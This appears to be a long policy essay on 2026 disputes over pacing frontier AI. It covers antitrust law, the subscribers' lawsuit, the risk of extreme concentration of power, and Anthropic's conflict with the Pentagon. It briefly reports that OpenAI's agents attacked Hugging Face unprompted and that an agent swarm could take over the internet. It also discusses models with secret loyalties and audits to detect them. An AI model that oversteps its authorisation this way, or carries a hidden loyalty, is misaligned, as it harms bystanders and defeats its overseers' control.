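People who otherwise want strong rules disagree about licensing, which would require developers to get the state's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested something similar to the US Senate in 2023, and many safety researchers like the idea because it can stop a dangerous model before anyone copies it. A competition lawyer would point out that OpenAI can afford to apply more easily than a start-up can. Lina Khan prefers enforcement and liability, which let new companies enter the market without permission but mostly take effect after someone has been hurt.

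AI ethics researchers are not clearly for or against licensing. Kak and Myers West's demand that companies prove a product is harmless before selling it comes close to a licence. One difference is what the regulator would examine. A test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon would not show whether a hospital's prediction tool works. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid the licensing question by letting developers train a model without first getting state approval.

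Open-weight models cause a similar disagreement. They give customers and governments an alternative to the leading companies, but the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. SB 1047 required an off switch only for models under the developer's direct control. Developers therefore didn't have to shut down downloaded copies, which would have been impossible, but those copies could keep running. The political meanings of the word "open" raise the stakes. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026) reports that speakers at a February 2026 panel, organised by the AI Now Institute and the Indian research group Aapti, argued that people use the word to stand for democracy, participation and national sovereignty as well as shared code.

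Some organisations want both openness and safety checks. Ford Foundation's *Reflections on Democracy* supports open-source models to promote competition, but also wants experts independent of the industry to test models rigorously before release. This works if the testers find the danger in time, but if they miss it, an open release is harder to correct than a closed one. A foundation that supports both policies still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept before a model is released.

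### Whether to believe the companies

The deepest disagreement is about the companies' own warnings. In October 2026 the New York City Council held a special hearing on AI after an AI researcher and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken publicly about its dangers. The local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) protested. New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026) asked the council to listen to New Yorkers instead of billionaires, and to pass bills against "real harms" that council members had already introduced. The branch also wants to regulate AI, and its complaint is about the legislative agenda.

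Other politicians on the left take such warnings as a reason to act. When Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that people could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists from AI companies would have to speak up before Congress acted. Sanders cited Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company and is harder to dismiss as promoting a product. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but pointed out that Wang had neither offered to stop Meta's work nor asked the government to stop it. Fithian wanted elected governments to set the agenda and negotiate a halt with China.

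His position suggests a way to combine fear of AI with distrust of its makers. A former manager of Mamdani's election campaign, writing on LessWrong as themayadecline (2026), proposed much the same to the safety community in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*. The post argues that any law that makes catastrophe much less likely will also reduce AI companies' profits, so safety campaigners should expect resistance from Anthropic as well as OpenAI. It also argues that lost jobs and denied health benefits make society less able to withstand a catastrophe. That gives safety campaigners a reason to support other people's causes, but this is one strategist's advice, and it is not yet clear how many will follow it.

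Campaigners can support a law that restricts AI companies without believing anything the companies say. They need to trust the companies much more to support a measure that grants new freedom because of the companies' warnings, such as an antitrust exemption that would let the companies slow down together.

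## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for slowing AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

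His plan included a pacing agreement, in which competing frontier developers would agree to slow the development of more capable models. He asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that the developers could discuss such an agreement. Many safety researchers saw this as a way out of a dangerous race, while antitrust lawyers saw it as a proposal by rivals to compete less.

### The request and the other companies' positions

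Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access to its systems. Developers in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, since it could do that alone.

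The legal difficulty comes from the agreement among developers. According to an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, they might limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also set checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue.

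CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to take part in them. But a waiver that covered only conversations would not be much use, because talking about limiting training achieves little unless limits follow. The request also seems to have grown. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

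Amodei thought regulation would be more effective than a private agreement. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes a passage from the same essay in which he says that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow down, because it would include those unwilling to cooperate.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving people confidence in its safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three didn't need a waiver to discuss it, according to a Reuters report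 in The Indian Express.

OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been right, because they were describing different kinds of cooperation. Existing law probably allows companies to warn each other about a dangerous flaw. It is legally much riskier for them to agree that nobody will train a larger model before next summer.

### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. Every contract restrains somebody, so the US Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company can slow its own work without violating Section 1.

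In an ordinary cartel, the members produce less and the price goes up. AI developers who agreed to slow down might charge the same price and serve just as many customers, but those customers would wait longer for better models. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a court could treat the slowdown as an output restriction, because competitors can limit the quality or pace of production as well as the quantity.

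Antitrust authorities have treated slower innovation as a harm before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Unlike those agreements, which kept cars dirtier, an agreement to slow AI is supposed to make it safer, but American courts give that difference less weight than one might expect.

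Courts use two tests. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain agreements without studying their effects, including price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, which have no purpose except to limit competition. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can respond that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect the choice of test to decide the outcome. They advise companies to invest jointly in safety research but keep their own timetables, because a court would view this very differently from a promise to slow down together.

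A pacing agreement may be illegal even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is too dangerous. An industry that believes it is too dangerous has to persuade Congress. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to defend poor clients until their fees went up, although they said that better pay would mean a better defence.

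AI companies could still argue that common safety standards help competition by giving customers reason to trust the product. The Court has also applied the rule of reason to industries that can't function without some agreement among rivals, such as sports leagues, which need common rules. But AI developers have managed without a joint timetable so far. They would also need to show a benefit to the market, and most victims of an AI-run attack on the internet would not be customers of the company responsible.

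Antitrust law is an incomplete way to judge AI safety because it counts what subscribers lose from a slowdown but largely leaves out what bystanders gain. That doesn't mean the companies should decide how to balance the two. The engineers' case suggests that American law leaves that decision to the legislature.

### Guidance, joint research and earlier proposals

Companies have several ways to cooperate without a new exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to stop it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this is a useful precedent for sharing warnings about dangerous model behaviour, but it fits less well when companies discuss release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation.

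A company can also describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The letter can persuade a judge, but it doesn't bind state authorities or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss if the ventures notify the government. This would help companies that want to build better safety tests together. But the act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' independent research, and the purpose of a pacing agreement is to restrict that research.

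A full exemption has to come from Congress, since agencies can interpret existing exemptions but can't create new ones. Congress has passed laws like this before. In 2020 the federal government used one of them, the Defense Production Act, to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Companies that kept to the approved plan had a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervised their meetings, and the agreement was temporary. Amodei's version would have been looser, because officials would not have had to attend meetings.

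*AI & Antitrust*, a 2021 article by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, anticipated the problem. It examined how each form of cooperation that AI governance researchers were recommending, from shared audits to promises to stop competing, might conflict with competition law. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Keeping that promise could be admirable from a safety point of view, but it would also remove one of the few competitors in the market.

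Hua and Belfield wrote mainly about European law, which explicitly exempts restrictive agreements that improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. A shared audit could meet these conditions more easily than a joint pause. Hua and Belfield argued that careful design could ease many of the conflicts with competition law. This is good advice for audits and information sharing, but it helps less with a slowdown, which is intended to restrict competition.

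In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed a scheme closer to Amodei's plan. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about it and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. *Coordinated pausing* describes four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, agree to follow the findings of a single auditor, or pause because the law requires it. The antitrust risk is greatest where developers have to agree to something, and it largely disappears if each developer acts alone or obeys a law.

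### Officials and antitrust experts

Regulators from both parties opposed an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let established companies cooperate. His predecessor Lina Khan said existing laws covered dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies could make safe products without coordinating, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on security.

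Stanley Woodward, the current head of the division, was more accommodating and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. But President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, so the White House seemed unlikely to push for an exemption. Some members of Congress also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

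The neo-Brandeisians were blunter than Woodward. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026), two Open Markets Institute researchers, dismissed the request for an exemption as a "ruse". But they also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported a similar balance of opinion on 17 November. The Chamber, America's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts from across the political spectrum whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was that it needed no exemption but agency guidance would help. Almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption. One expert said industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that letting agencies trade competition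 against safety would encourage them to trade it against any other goal, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. A third wanted binding rules for frontier models because developers had already shown that their incentives didn't protect the public.

The Chamber chose these experts, so their answers don't show what the whole profession thinks. They specialize in antitrust and have no special knowledge of how dangerous AI is. Still, their agreement is notable given how much Khan's supporters and critics disagree about monopoly.

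### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mostly on the companies' public statements. They quote Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to July 2026, when the leading developers signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

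The request for a waiver helps the plaintiffs because it suggests Amodei knew that some coordination might be illegal. Altman's remark is weaker evidence because, in full, he said that OpenAI can start building confidence in its safety, not that it had agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs also have to show an actual agreement. Competitors may watch each other and make similar choices, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required more than parallel behaviour before such a case can proceed. The chief executives endorsed different versions of the plan, and none publicly accepted a specific limit.

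Harm may also be hard to prove, because subscribers would have to show that the models they pay for would have improved faster without the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs are not hostile to AI safety. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Antitrust law also allows competitors to lobby together for a rule that they could not legally agree among themselves to impose.

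Guidance might not satisfy the companies, because these subscribers could have brought their suit even if the Justice Department had approved the talks in advance.

### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

Smaller companies worried more about their own survival than about subscribers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a few companies with common commercial interests should not set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". His co-founder Nick Frosst said a private slowdown would lock in the advantage of the companies with the most compute, capital and distribution, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warned that rivals that can't compete on quality have to sell themselves or close.

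All of them might gain from this argument, just as Anthropic might gain from a slowdown. But Amodei gave their argument some support when he wrote that coordination would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on what it restricts. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best ones. Suppose that gap stays constant as long as everyone works at full speed:

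- If everyone stops for a year, the institute is still six months behind when work resumes.
- If everyone works at half speed, it needs a year instead of six months to reach the level the leaders are at today, so the gap doubles.
- If only developers at the frontier have to stop, it catches up after six months.

A pause that applies only at the frontier would therefore reduce the leaders' technical advantage. But they would keep their customers and data centres, so Frosst's objection would still partly apply. The effect would also depend on whether the pause covered training and internal use or only public releases. If the leaders could keep improving models in private, their lead would grow while outsiders thought development had paused.

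### Do companies need an agreement to slow down?

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thought the companies could slow down whenever they liked. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and so set its pace. He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". He also thought they had good commercial reasons for caution, because customers want reliable products and a serious cyberattack would expose the developer to huge claims for damages.

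Events have partly supported him. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But these delays lasted only weeks, whereas Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Liability also gives a company only a limited incentive to avoid a catastrophe, because it can't pay more in damages than it owns.

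In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, explain why companies that would prefer to slow down might still race. They compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one hunter doubts that the others will stay, he will leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

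Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose each of two developers gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 3 if it races while the other slows, and 0 if it slows while the other races. If p is the probability that the other will slow down, a developer does better by slowing when:

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

Each side needs to be fairly confident about the other. Landemore and Tang would create that confidence through verification and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of risk would not reassure a rival, let alone the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang instead propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments.

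The argument holds only if a lead is worth less than shared safety. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the condition would become p > 2, which no probability can satisfy. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and trust would not help. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang say the AI race isn't one. They may be right about people who fear a catastrophe that would ruin the winner too. But Musk and Altman may not share Amodei's estimate of the danger, and an investor who thinks the danger is small would see a lead as extremely valuable.

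Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, doubts that good intentions can outweigh financial incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would have to face penalties for racing. A citizens' assembly can't impose those by itself, but it could help a legislature decide the rules.

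### Designs that answer the objections

The critics object to different parts of a slowdown, so no single safeguard would satisfy them all.

| Design | Objection it answers | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public rule | Competitors would decide for themselves how much to compete | Companies can lobby to shape the rule |
| Outside supervision | Companies could cheat, or use safety talks to discuss prices and products | Supervisors need independence, access and penalties |
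| End date | A temporary agreement could become a permanent cartel | The danger may still exist when the agreement ends |
| Open membership | The leaders could exclude or surprise smaller rivals | A large group is harder to organise and monitor |

A public rule does the most to resolve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement among themselves. It also covers developers that would refuse to join a voluntary plan. Some safety researchers prefer a public rule too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

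Amodei's later proposals focus on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He also restated the second step of his original plan, in which democratic governments and industry would now govern the pace together.

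According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait and would set capability thresholds. No company could train or deploy a model beyond these thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers them to limits on computing power but doesn't propose specific values.

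This version addresses many of the objections to a waiver. Smaller companies could keep working until they reached the frontier, and regulators could block a dangerous model without asking its developer's rivals. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. But Ferguson could still worry that testing requirements would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, because they would face their largest new costs just as they began to threaten the leaders. Clear thresholds and a fixed deadline for the agency's decision would reduce that problem.

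Outside supervision is the weakest part of the plan so far. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as his model are effective because the government can punish the bank. Sacks and The American Conservative question METR's independence. METR reportedly takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties give rivals a reason to want a public agency to choose and pay evaluators, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

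Access is another difficulty. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have received less than "employee-like access" suggests, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Public inspectors would meet the same resistance, but a law could require companies to admit them and punish inspectors who leak secrets.

An end date would have made Amodei's original request easier to accept. A two-year exemption, for example, would require companies to show Congress what they had achieved before they could continue. An automatic review makes more sense for a safety rule than automatic expiry, because the danger might be greater in two years than it is now.

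China Daily mocked Amodei's plan as a club with rules but no guest list. Under open membership, smaller developers and outsiders such as universities could help write the standards, rather than just sign what the leading companies have already written, while the restrictions applied only to companies at the frontier. Open membership would answer Gomez's complaint about who makes the rules, but it would not make China join. Amodei said that a global agreement must be almost impossible to cheat on, or limited enough that cheating would not threaten a country's survival.

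Some people think even the new plan is too weak. They disagree with its supporters about how much delay the danger justifies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts doubt the plan would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar responded by promoting the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders had proposed. Antitrust law would not block a ban, because it would be a public rule.

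Who has the power to block a model also matters. Before the November essay, Anthropic had shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices, and it leaked. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz discusses Cimino's explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds the bill as a whole unacceptable. Going to court would delay action against a model that is already dangerous, but it would also make it harder for an administration to block one company's model as a favour to another.

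## Whether ordinary remedies reduce the risk of extreme concentration

80,000 Hours counts only a few dozen people working against extreme concentration of power, but it includes only those who intend to work on that problem. If ordinary antitrust or privacy work also makes a coup less likely, the problem is less neglected than it appears from this count; otherwise, those few dozen people may be the entire effort.

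80,000 Hours says nobody knows yet which remedies work, because so few people have tried anything, and that even its complete list of proposals might leave much of the problem unsolved. The list includes ordinary reforms, such as protecting whistleblowers, and technical work, such as training AI to follow the law. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince them that their rivals are about to do so and that they should move first.

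Ordinary reforms may also weaken as AI speeds up, because, as Hadshar told Qureshi, existing checks on power developed at human speed.

### Present harms as risk factors

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give reasons to think ordinary work helps. They argue that AI systems already in use could make a later catastrophe more likely, even if nobody ever builds AGI. They take the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, meaning a situation that may not be a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. For example, a war between great powers might not destroy humanity, but it could push governments to develop and use worse weapons.

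Several of their examples concern power. In 2021 Australia proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Before the two sides agreed, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that gives way to such threats may find it harder to regulate the same companies when more is at stake. Recommendation algorithms can polarise voters, and polarised legislatures struggle to pass laws on any serious risk. Surveillance systems are spreading faster than the laws that govern them, which makes a lasting repressive autocracy more likely.

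This is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present it as a hypothesis. They diagram causes and effects without estimating the strength of the links, and they largely leave out ways AI could reduce the same risks. Many of the links lead to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or uncontrolled AI. Surveillance has the most direct connection to permanent tyranny, so their argument makes a stronger case for limiting surveillance than for breaking up Google.

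Fixing a present harm doesn't always remove the risk factor behind it. A city that corrects a biased fraud detector will accuse fewer innocent people, but a future autocrat would inherit a more accurate tool. Someone who cares about both present and future harm therefore has a reason to prefer remedies that remove a dangerous capacity, such as deleting linked databases, over remedies that improve it.

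### Six remedies and four routes

The table compares six remedies across four routes to extreme concentration. "Economic dominance" covers both a company that outgrows the rest of the economy and a government that depends on AI companies for its revenue. The entries are untested judgements about how each remedy would affect each route.

| Remedy | Coup by state leaders | Coup by company insiders | Economic dominance | Epistemic interference |
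|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control and break-ups | Little effect: leaders can use any supplier's AI | Helps: rivals can expose and resist a plot | Helps against a single giant, but not against dependence on AI revenue | Helps a little, if rival AI advisers have different biases |
| Interoperability | Can backfire: leaders can easily replace a supplier that refuses | Helps: customers can quickly leave a suspect supplier | Helps: the largest company can't trap its customers | Helps: people can compare advisers |
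| Surveillance limits | Helps: opponents can organise more safely | Little effect: plotters inside a company don't need cameras | Little effect | Helps if the limits also cover data that companies hold |
| Whistleblower protection and transparency | Helps if it covers the army and secret work | Helps while companies still need human staff | Little effect | Helps: outsiders learn how companies train AI advisers |
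| Wider access to strong models | Helps if courts and legislatures get access | Helps: insiders lose their exclusive advantage | Helps: other businesses can compete | Mixed: citizens and propagandists both gain |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Little effect if the AI obeys leaders openly; can backfire by weakening companies as a check | Helps: auditors can find the loyalty before anyone uses it | Little effect | Helps against deliberate bias, less against accidental bias |

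Surveillance limits are probably the most useful ordinary remedy against state leaders. A new regime's police would find it harder to identify the organisers of a strike if they had less old camera footage and fewer phone records to search. The limits do little to stop executives from building a secret loyalty into a model, because that requires access to the model's training, not to cameras. But 80,000 Hours also worries that a company could use AI to tailor its lobbying to each member of Congress. If the limits covered commercial data, the company would know less about those members.

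Whistleblower protection helps only if somebody knows about a plot and can talk about it. Today, several engineers might notice a strange change to a model's training. As AI takes over their work, fewer people will be able to notice, so the protection will become less effective even as the danger grows. The law also doesn't cover everyone who might discover a plot. California's SB 53 could protect an engineer at an AI company, but not an army officer who discovered that a new weapons system obeyed the president regardless of the law.

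*AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several groups so that no single group has exclusive access. 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to Congress and auditors when a general release would be too dangerous. Legislators could then use equally capable AI to examine what the president's AI had recommended.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes the dangers of AI seriously but argues that restricting access in the name of safety lets a few companies decide who can work at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed it after criticism. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would give independent scientists state-of-the-art models and enough compute to do frontier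 research. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. It could still help guard against insiders who hide behaviour in a model, because checking for such behaviour should cost much less than training a new model.

Antitrust has a limited effect on economic dominance. Merger control can prevent one company from outgrowing its competitors, but five competing companies could still replace most workers and pay most of a country's taxes. Ministers would then depend on five companies instead of one. Reducing that dependence would require other policies, such as spreading ownership of the companies more widely.

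Competition between AI advisers has a similar limitation. If one company's model exaggerates the benefits of a merger, a user can ask another company's model, but all AI companies gain from light regulation, so all their models could be biased in its favour. Hadshar and 80,000 Hours want tools that help people understand events and act together, though Hadshar acknowledges that a tool which helps citizens coordinate could also help people planning a coup.

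### Competition and the two kinds of coup

A head of state already commands the army and can buy AI from any company, so he doesn't need a monopoly. Suppose that each company has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to build a military system that obeys him personally, and that each decides independently. These numbers are invented. With n companies, the chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

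Breaking up an AI monopoly could make it easier for someone planning a coup to find a willing supplier. If each company independently had a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would rise from 20 per cent with one company to 67 per cent with five. The true effect is probably smaller, because companies watch one another and a public refusal by one might encourage the others to refuse. Finding a supplier is also only one step towards a coup.

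Several competing developers are a real protection against company insiders, however. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that they have both the expertise and the incentive to expose one another's misconduct. A plotter in one of five companies has four rivals. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of discovering a secret loyalty (another invented number), the chance that at least one would discover it is:

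1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

A monopolist that tried to seize power would have no rivals to discover the attempt. Competition also gives developers a reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them to themselves, which reduces insiders' advantage over everyone else. If insiders did try to seize power, the government could turn to another company for comparable AI. An antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown could weaken the protection that rivals provide if it made them reluctant to accuse one another.

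*AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is a good defence against an AI system with a secret loyalty, because that system would control only part of the army. It is weaker against a president, who could replace any supplier whose systems refused illegal orders. A law requiring all military AI to refuse such orders would constrain the president more directly, since changing suppliers would not avoid it.

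### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can limit how a government uses the company's AI. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. The department later demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It believed Claude could not yet do either safely, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data.

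The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting between Anthropic and the Defense Department on 24 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

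Hegseth's remark about other vendors fits the argument that competition makes refusals less effective. A monopolist would have been harder to replace, though the government could still have tried to compel it. Anthropic's restrictions were a weak check even before the dispute, because they were only contract terms, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude.

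The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply-chain-risk designation made under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might change Claude to block military tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant to the legal definition of a risk.

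In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

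The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. This range of support suggests that people who disagree about how to regulate AI companies can still unite when a government tries to coerce one.

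The government also has a democratic argument, which is that voters elected Trump and not Anthropic's chief executive. The appeals court's majority worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. A company that could stop an army's AI at will would have some of the power that safety researchers fear. The department said it wanted only lawful uses, so the dispute wasn't about a coup either. If Congress banned mass surveillance with AI, the department would have to obey the ban whichever company it bought from, and the public would not have to rely on a supplier to refuse.

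### One Western AGI project or several

Some proposals for governing AI would do the opposite of a break-up and combine Western efforts to build AGI in a single project. The main arguments for this are that the companies would no longer race one another and that one project could better protect its models against theft.

Forethought doubts that either benefit would be large. Governments could regulate a race between several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies examine one another's models or publish safety research to look more responsible. A single American project might also lead China to speed up its work. Combining the companies' compute could speed up American progress, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it. The project would probably be more secure, but it would also be a more valuable target, so other countries might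 try harder and sooner to steal its models.

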